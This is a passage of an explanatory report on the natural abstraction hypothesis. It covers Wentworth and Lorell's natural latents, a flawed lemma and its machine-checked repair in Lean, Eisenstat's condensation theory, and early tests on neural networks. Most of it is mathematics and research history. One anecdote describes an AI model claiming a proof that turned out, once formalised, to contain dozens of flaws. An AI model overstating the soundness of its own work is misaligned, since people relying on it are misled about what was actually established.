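Wentworth regards his hypothesis as an empirical claim that experiments must settle, and he originally meant the theory to make those experiments possible. Three times in 2021 he expected to run them soon, but by March 2023 he had published no major test. He had tried to compute abstractions in Conway's Game of Life, which basically didn't work, and in an image-generating network, which he said worked quite well. He had not written up either attempt.

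Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested an experiment in which one trains a model of what handwritten digits look like, then starts with a picture of a 6 and resamples it pixel by pixel for a long time. If the picture is still a 6, perhaps in the same handwriting, then the information that survives resampling resembles what people would call the picture's content. If it has become a 3 or a blur, that counts against the definition. They admitted that the proposal had serious problems, including that errors in the trained model could decide the result.

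Wentworth liked the idea and said he had run similar checks on digit-recognising networks the summer before. He answered the general complaint by saying that he ran experiments when he would learn something from them. He was already fairly confident in a rough version of the hypothesis, and for the details he was unsure about, he couldn't yet tell whether an experiment would measure the right thing.

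### When to be precise

A disagreement about method lay behind several of these exchanges. Wentworth holds that one should add formality only when it is the right formality. If the correct definition is still unknown, a complete proof has to rest on an ad hoc one, and the effort goes into a theorem about the wrong thing. He thinks universities reward work that is easy to defend more than work that finds the truth quickly, and that full proofs and watertight experiments are often examples of this. His view has some merit, since Shimi hurried to a formula for goal-directedness and regretted it, and Garrabrant keeps ideas vague on purpose.

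Jenner agreed that much academic work is defensive and said some of his own had been. But he thought more precision would have led to true and useful results sooner, and that researchers can also fail by thinking about important problems for years without producing anything others can use. Chan, Lang and Jenner had split Wentworth's hypothesis into nine separate claims, which by itself made it easier to see which ones a theorem supported.

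Soares used a concrete example to answer another of Wentworth's arguments, that a market can pass up a certain gain that a single agent would take. Suppose someone offers a market of two people, Alice and Bob, a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. In the next deal, Alice would gain $3 and Bob would lose $1, so Bob refuses. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 better off. Soares pointed out that two sensible people would accept both, or agree in advance to compensate whoever lost. He had failed several times to make this point in general terms, but the example changed Wentworth's mind during the conversation.

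That example needed no theorem or final definition, and neither did finding the worst gap in the work on abstraction. Writing down exactly what the telephone theorem assumes and what it concludes would have shown that the size of the summary appears in neither. Wentworth's reason for delay applies to choosing definitions and proving things about them, but it is a much weaker reason for leaving it unclear what one has already proved.

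### Does it depend on who is looking?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 essay, raises a different objection, that minds share concepts because the minds are alike. A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", but an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera won't. Honeybees respond to a dance that indicates how far away the flowers are, but people needed years of study to understand it.

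The clearest example is a game on a 6 by 6 board of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black ones in the central 4 by 4 block. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". They have the same world, senses and memory, but develop different concepts because their goals differ. A player with unlimited memory might form no concepts and just store an instruction for each of the 36 squares.

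The essay concludes that the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, which brings it close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

The first reply in the discussion defended the hypothesis by restricting it to capable, general-purpose systems. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but as their abilities grew they built instruments and formed the concepts anyway. A narrow system may use only a few natural abstractions, depending on its goals, but a general one will be able to learn any of them when it needs to. The defender accepted that if general systems with different goals failed to converge, this would count against the hypothesis. A system could always avoid natural abstractions by simulating everything in full detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Another commenter proposed putting both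 players on the same board. Each would then have to predict what the other would do, so the first player would also need "rim" and "middle".

These replies are reasonable, but they change the claim. If one system learns another's concepts in order to predict it, the physics of the board did not cause the convergence. And if "capable" just means "uses the natural abstractions", the hypothesis is true by definition.

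Wentworth has accepted part of the objection in the case of the gas. Knowing the pressure doesn't help an observer who cares only about where one particular particle is, so it's unclear why pressure should be a natural concept for that observer. He answered that observers can't freely choose their summary, because chaos prevents anyone with ordinary instruments from predicting the particle's later position better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. When pressed, he agreed that this makes the summary relative to what an observer can measure. But he thought general intelligence would reduce the differences between observers. In a board game whose winning conditions are announced only near the end, a good player spends the early turns gathering resources and information that would be useful whatever those conditions turn out to be. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know what it will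 need to achieve later has reason to learn many abstractions and to build instruments that extend its senses.

Philosophers of physics question even the gas example. Defining the gas's entropy requires sorting its possible states into groups that count as the same, and the laws of motion don't determine how to group them. Temperature also doesn't correspond to the same physical quantity in every system. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of motion of the molecules, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. If even the standard example requires an observer to make choices, "tree" will surely require more of them.

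This argument works better for entropy than for energy. Energy, particle number and volume don't depend on how anyone groups the states, and Wentworth's account requires only that these quantities persist while other information disappears. But which information survives depends on the timescale, and the observer has to choose one because the physics of the gas doesn't settle which period matters. A billionth of a second after a measurement, much besides the energy is still useful for prediction, and if the gas leaks heat, even the measured energy eventually becomes useless.

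### Do neural networks converge?

Artificial neural networks offer a more direct test, since researchers can train many of them and look inside. The early results were mixed. Image-recognition networks with different designs often develop similar detectors for edges and curves. Yixuan Li and colleagues found in 2015 that separately trained networks shared some features, but that other features appeared in only one network. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda reported in 2023 that networks trained on a problem from algebra could learn different representations, and in a different order, even with the same design and the same order of training data.

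In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Networks trained for different purposes and on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, seem to represent things in increasingly similar ways. Huh and colleagues suggest that the networks are all approaching one statistical model of reality.

By 2026 the main dispute was over what explains the similarity. Critics point out that almost all of these networks learn from data made by people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions and web pages. A network trained on pictures of cars and another trained on sentences about cars may agree because both learned from people who already had the concept "car". If so, their agreement doesn't show that a system trained on very different data, such as simulations of quantum physics, would have concepts we could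 recognise. Edge detectors are also weak evidence, because they are close to the best way to encode small patches of almost any photograph.

The chess program AlphaZero is harder to explain this way. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so it can't have copied the human chess concepts that researchers found in its internal activity. But chess is a small domain with fixed rules, and AlphaZero had the same goal as human players, so *Abstractions are not Natural* would predict agreement here too. The researchers were also looking for human concepts, and such a search is likely to miss any that humans don't have.

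At the end of 2025, Wentworth described the study of networks as the less developed half of his programme. He wants a general law for how patterns in the world come to be represented inside a trained system, so that one could find natural abstractions by looking inside the system without knowing them in advance. He doesn't have one, and called the area "wide open". On the physical side, he now states the telephone theorem more cautiously, saying that information must be *approximately* conserved to travel any considerable distance. He still lists as unsolved which ways of representing the information are natural and how to find the laws that relate high-level variables to one another. For instance, a theory that picked out pressure, volume and temperature would not also supply the gas law that connects them.

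## Natural latents and condensation as conditions for shared concepts

Two models can make the same predictions but have different internal structures. W. V. O. Quine popularised this point about scientific theories in 1975, and it is an obstacle to the hope that a person and an AI system will share concepts. Wentworth's theorems about redundant information did not address it directly, and they applied only to infinite systems. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask a narrower question that has an exact answer for finite systems.

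Alice and Bob each have a probability model of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and they agree on the probability of every combination of values. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which is a variable they posit but don't observe. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses?

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two pages of the same newspaper, which is in either English or French, and the pages are unrelated apart from their language. Alice's latent is the language. Bob's might be the language together with the editor's mood, or even the full text of page one. Either would tell Bob the language, so he can work out Alice's latent from his own. If her latent were the full text of page one, he might not be able to, because his could be the text of page two.

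### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ. It is redundant if we can work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Each condition has an error in bits:

- mediation error: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the dependence that remains once we know Λ
- redundancy errors: H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains once we know one page

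A natural latent meets both conditions, exactly or with small errors. The language of the newspaper meets them exactly. The text of page one meets only the mediation condition, and a constant such as "this is a newspaper" meets only the redundancy condition. The temperature of a box of gas is approximately a natural latent between two well-separated chunks of the gas, since either chunk gives a good estimate of it and the chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

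The errors also let the theory handle middle distances, as critics of Wentworth's earlier theorems had asked. In the game of telephone with one perfectly copied bit and one noisy bit, the copied bit is redundant between the first message and any later one. Its mediation error is the information the noisy bit still carries about the first message, which falls with every step. We can therefore say how good a summary the copied bit is at each distance without taking a limit.

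The main theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, with no errors. Then there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Now fix a value of Λ. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent variables can always be equal only if neither of them varies. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ. With errors, the same reasoning gives

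H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

If Alice's latent is natural, then it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so his determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each counts as a mediator because knowing it leaves no dependence between the two to explain. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Natural latents are therefore exactly the latents with the guarantee. It also follows that two natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂ are functions of each other.

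In his post on ad hoc definitions, Wentworth asked for requirements that rule out every rival formula. This result comes close to meeting that standard, because Wentworth and Lorell derive the two conditions from something a person might want: a concept that others are guaranteed to be able to recover. A scientist could want the same guarantee that the concepts of an old theory will be recoverable in a future theory, which takes Bob's place. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* reaches an equivalent conclusion from assumptions no stronger than theirs, stated with mutual information instead of diagrams.

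### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (batch X₁) and takes the median, which is 1 if most flips were heads and 0 if most were tails. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips (batch X₂).

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second usually allows Carol to guess it. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all 1,001² combinations of head counts and find that 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median remain on average. We can check this roughly. Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03 from a thousand flips, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That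 happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to 1 bit.

The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 0 + 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The true figure is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here. Wentworth and Lorell's simpler version, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, gives a bound of 0.12 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it mediates badly between the two batches. They have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the median accounts for only 0.94 of them. If you know only that most flips were heads, you can't tell whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time, so one batch still gives you a lot of information about the other.

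### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know that feature. Many pairs of variables don't meet this condition. In this report's first table of feeds and opinions, for example, a political feed and strong opinions go together three times out of four. All four combinations occur, so the only feature of the feed that always equals a feature of the opinions is a constant, which leaves their 0.19 bits of mutual information unexplained. Using the feed itself as the latent removes that dependence, but someone who knows only a user's opinions is still uncertain about the feed by 0.81 bits.

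A natural latent always exists if we allow a large enough error, because even a constant then qualifies. The theory is therefore informative only when the errors are small compared with the information that X₁ and X₂ share. The proven error bounds also grow with the number of variables, so for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls into two variables, with the first 500 as X₁ and the rest as X₂.

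### A conjecture about noisy latents

Wentworth and Lorell also list the bias of a die as a natural latent. It can't strictly satisfy the definition, because no finite number of rolls reveals every decimal place of the bias. They had earlier used a looser definition to include such cases. A *stochastic* natural latent has the same mediation condition, but its redundancy errors are I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). These are small if, once we know one observation, the other adds little information about the latent. The stricter definition, which uses H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), describes a *deterministic* natural latent.

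A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the temperature of your bathroom as an everyday example. It affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Suppose that once you have checked one, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking the other. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, although you still don't know it exactly. Wentworth agreed and added that the deterministic latent would be roughly whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

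Does a good stochastic latent always come with a deterministic one that is nearly as good? For Carol's coin, the bias has stochastic errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, a total of 1, because a second batch narrows the plausible range of biases by a factor of √2, which is worth half a bit. To get a deterministic latent, we can take the share of heads in the first batch and round it to one of several equal steps. The errors, in bits, are roughly these:

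| Steps | Uncertainty given the second batch | Dependence left between batches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant) | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

With 64 steps, the total error rises back above 2, because the second batch is no longer enough to determine which step the first one fell in. With 16 steps, the total error is only about 30% above that of the exact bias. The conjecture is that every stochastic latent similarly has a deterministic counterpart whose error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's error. If so, researchers can use the cleaner deterministic definition and lose little.

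In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture, hoping for a multiple of about 2 or 3. In May they added *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, on whether some nearly deterministic latent always captures everything that is redundant, since a good enough answer would also settle the first question. Nobody claimed either prize, and in August 2025 they published their own proof of the conjecture and closed the bounty.

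### The flaw in the first proof

The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* about latents whose two stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. If we discard such a latent's value and draw a new one using only X₂, one error becomes zero by construction. The lemma was that the other is at most 9ε.

The argument had three steps. The first mixed the latent with a constant, so that it kept its original value only with some small probability p. This multiplied every error by p, so it seemed enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors. The errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another and are awkward to combine. The second step replaced them with ordinary geometric distances, which approximate them when the two distributions are nearly the same. The third added three distances of √(ε/2) each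 and converted the sum back into an error of 9ε.

The second step fails because shrinking two probabilities by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.4 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other. Dividing both by 1,000 makes the difference tiny, but the first probability is still four times the second. The true divergence is then about 27% larger than the approximation, however far we shrink the probabilities. If the ratio is 1,000 instead of 4, the divergence is about three times the approximation, and this factor grows without limit as the ratio increases.

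Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found this in October 2025. They had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the bound. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, recall that this took about 20 hours. Their first clue came from a numerical search, which found a case with an error more than 10 times ε. One of them, convinced it was a rounding error, spent a full day looking for it in the code. They posted the example, recomputed at higher precision, in the discussion of *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they had seen similar counterexamples and had also attributed them to numerical error. Harwood and Gillen soon strengthened the example until the ratio of the error to ε had no upper limit.

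People who hadn't worked on the theory could find this mistake because the lemma contained a number. A program can search for a case that breaks a limit of 9ε, but not for one that breaks a claim such as "most of the information survives". The people who first stated the lemma still missed the mistake, despite this precision, because they explained away the evidence they had.

The flaw did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, whose proof doesn't use the lemma. But Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory. They began posting repairs in the comments. One was a conjecture about combining such errors, but Lorell's numerical test refuted its most general form. With help from a language model, they then proved a version for the two redundancy conditions. Lorell also repaired the lemma by using a different measure of error,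 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, though it was unclear whether that was the right measure.

Meanwhile, Harwood and Gillen looked for counterexamples to the conjecture. The worst case they found had a ratio of about 1.82, and they nearly proved that this is the maximum when X₁ and X₂ are both fair coin tosses. They also tried to prove the general case using three deterministic latents that are always available, namely a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂. The best of these has an error equal to the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). A commenter showed that these three latents aren't enough to prove the general case. If X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, the shared bits are an exact natural latent, yet all three quantities equal k. Harwood and Gillen gave up in January 2026 and suggested that an automated theorem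 prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

### The machine-checked proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, announced a proof that he had produced by spending about a month on ways of getting frontier language models to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. For finite X₁ and X₂ and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function Γ of X₁ and X₂ such that

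H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) ≤ C × [I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)],

with C = 1771.

The size of the constant C affects how useful the theorem is. Two yes-or-no variables share at most 1 bit, so a latent with only one possible value always has a total error of 1 bit or less. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on that only if the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.0006 bits. Others soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96, which raises the threshold to about 0.01 bits. Lorell expects the true value to be around 2. A commenter has shown that it is at least 1.948, so there is a worse case than the worst one Harwood and Gillen found. Another proof, written mainly by GPT-5.6, covers any number of variables.

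There is unusually good evidence that the proof establishes the intended statement. Someone else had formalised the conjecture without AI before Lorell's post, and Lorell's proof needed only a little extra code to settle that version too. Another commenter's failed attempt shows why this check was useful. He had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Fable to prove the same thing. The model claimed a similar result, but it found and fixed dozens of flaws when he made it formalise the argument, and he gave up after a further week.

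The proof has so far provided very little insight. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, calling it unfit for even "impolite human company". When asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, he said he had no idea and had not studied the proof closely. One of the people who worked on improving the proof also doubted that the conjecture was particularly important to the wider research on abstraction. The result makes the deterministic definition safe to use when errors are very small, but it doesn't yet provide a way to find the deterministic latent.

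The discussion clarified why the theorem adds the three errors together. A commenter wanted a stronger version, in which Γ must mediate at least as well as Λ and only the redundancy errors may grow. Claude Opus 5 refuted it with an example, restated here with feeds and opinions. In it, Λ reveals the feed 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This removes 1% of the 0.19 bits of dependence, with a redundancy error of 1% of 0.81 bits. A constant mediates slightly worse than Λ, so the stronger version excludes it. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.81 bits, which is 100 times Λ's. Revealing the feed more rarely makes this ratio as large as we like.

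### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that explains everything a set of observations has in common. In many sets, some information is common to many of the observations and some to only a few. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles these cases by describing how to organise information so that it is easy to use.

Shannon asked how to encode data as briefly as possible when the receiver will want all of it. With the best code, the receiver may have to decode everything before looking anything up. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains Eisenstat's alternative with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags that show which questions it bears on, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions.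 The aim is to minimize the amount of text clerks have to fetch, no matter how much is stored.

Suppose a town has three shops, and each shop's daily report records whether it rained in the town and whether the shop made a profit. Rain and the three profits are independent, and each is as likely as not, so the reports contain 4 bits in total. A visitor may ask for one, two or all three reports. No filing system can cost less than the entropy of the reports the visitor wants:

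| Filing system | One report | Two reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| One compressed file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One notebook per shop | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A notebook for rain, plus one for each shop's profit | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The compressed file is ideal by Shannon's standard but wasteful for a visitor who wants one report. With separate notebooks, the clerk has to fetch the information about rain again for every shop. Only the last system reaches the minimum for every possible request, which Eisenstat calls a perfect condensation. The notebooks represent latent variables, and we arrived at "rain" as a separate concept without being told to look for it.

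Eisenstat's objectivity theorem limits how far two perfect condensations can differ. Another clerk might replace each profit notebook with one that records whether the shop's profit *matched* the rain (a profit on a wet day, or a loss on a dry one). This system is exactly as efficient, because the clerk always has the rain notebook to hand when reading the other. The two clerks' notebooks for shop 1 are not translations of each other, but each contains the same information when combined with the rain notebook. The theorem generalizes this to any set of questions. If we collect all the notebooks whose tags include every question in the set, the collections from any two perfect condensations are functions of each other.

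For condensations that are only nearly perfect, the theorem is weaker and more complicated, because information can end up in neighbouring notebooks. Eisenstat illustrates this with a tree and one of its branches. If the large-scale shape of the tree is clear without looking at the branch, the two concepts are easy to separate, but if the branch is a big part of the tree, it is harder to say which notebook the information belongs in.

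### How condensation differs from natural latents

The two theories have much the same redundancy condition. In a perfect condensation, it must be possible to work out a shared notebook's contents from any one of the answers it has a tag for. The rain meets this condition, since every shop's report includes it. Demski uses a coin's bias as an example of a notebook with all the tags. But a single flip gives only about 0.28 bits of information about an unknown bias, so here too one has to group the flips into batches first.

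Now suppose shops 1 and 2 share a delivery van, and their reports also record whether it arrived. No natural latent covers all three shops, because the first two reports are still dependent given the rain alone, and a latent that also includes the van can't be read from shop 3's report. But condensation can add a notebook for the van, tagged for shops 1 and 2, and each request still requires reading only the minimum.

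Work comparing the two theories in March 2026 showed how far each can be converted into the other. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation with at most twice the error by putting the latent in one notebook with all the tags and giving each observation its own notebook. In the other direction, we can collect every notebook in a condensation that has more than one tag. The result mediates, but we may need all the observations except one to recover it. In the town, any two reports are enough to recover both the rain and the van, but shop 3's report alone is not. We get a natural latent in the full sense only when nothing is shared by only some of the observations. The theorem that two natural latents must agree is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

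Some data cannot be condensed perfectly. Let X and Y be two fair coin tosses, and let Z record whether they differ. Any one answer contains 1 bit, any two contain 2 bits, and all three still contain only 2 bits. Perfect condensation would therefore require reading as many bits for two answers as for all three, so no notebook could have just one tag. But if every notebook has at least two tags, the bits read for X, Y and Z separately add up to at least twice the total size of the notebooks, or 4 bits, while perfect condensation requires them to add up to 3.

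Demski adds that condensation, like much of information theory, doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that its rules about tags are hard to justify except by the results they produce. For example, if visitors asked only one question at a time, the clerk could keep a separate notebook for each question, with no reason to have shared concepts. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach is too objective, and wants a theory of what different minds have in common that doesn't require a single correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because there is essentially one right answer wherever a perfect condensation exists.

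### What Alice and Bob must already share

Both theories take the choice of observed variables as given. Alice and Bob must agree on what X₁ and X₂ are and on the probability of every combination of their values. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but assume this agreement is exact.

How the observations are split can determine which concepts exist. If X₁ is the report from shop 1 and X₂ the report from shop 3, the natural latent is the rain. Suppose Bob instead splits the same information by subject, with the town's weather as X₁ and the shops' profits as X₂. These are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant, and the rain is now one of the observations. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this difficulty about Wentworth's earlier definition, and the new theorems assume a solution to it.

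The guarantee also ensures only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. As with the two hashed numbers, nobody may be able to compute it in practice. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which latents. The guarantee further requires that Bob's model use a latent that mediates, and a trained network that predicts well doesn't obviously contain one.

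*Natural Latents* includes no experiments on networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite other people's evidence that concepts converge, such as the recognisable features researchers find inside language models and the working networks they get by merging parts of separately trained ones. This evidence supports the hypothesis that motivates the theory, but those studies did not measure mediation or redundancy.

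Condensation was first tested, on a small scale, in spring 2026. An experimenter extracted three sets of features from the internal activity of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and scored them as though they were notebooks, with positions in the text as the questions. The first set came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activity using features of which only a few are active at a time. The second came from principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, and the third consisted of random directions. On the opening words of children's stories, the autoencoder's features scored best and the random directions scored worst.

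On a different task, the older method scored higher. The model had to recognise which of 50 words had just been repeated, and the experimenter allowed each method only four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder's features each picked out a single word. A feature active for one word in 50 carries 0.14 bits, whereas one active for a fifth of the words carries 0.72, so four coarse features convey far more about which word was repeated. The score correctly reflects this difference, but the result depends heavily on the experimenter's limit of four features.

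This trial ranked methods for extracting features but did not test the objectivity theorem. One could test the theorem by training two autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points, keeping the cases where both score well, and checking whether the features with the same tags carry the same information.
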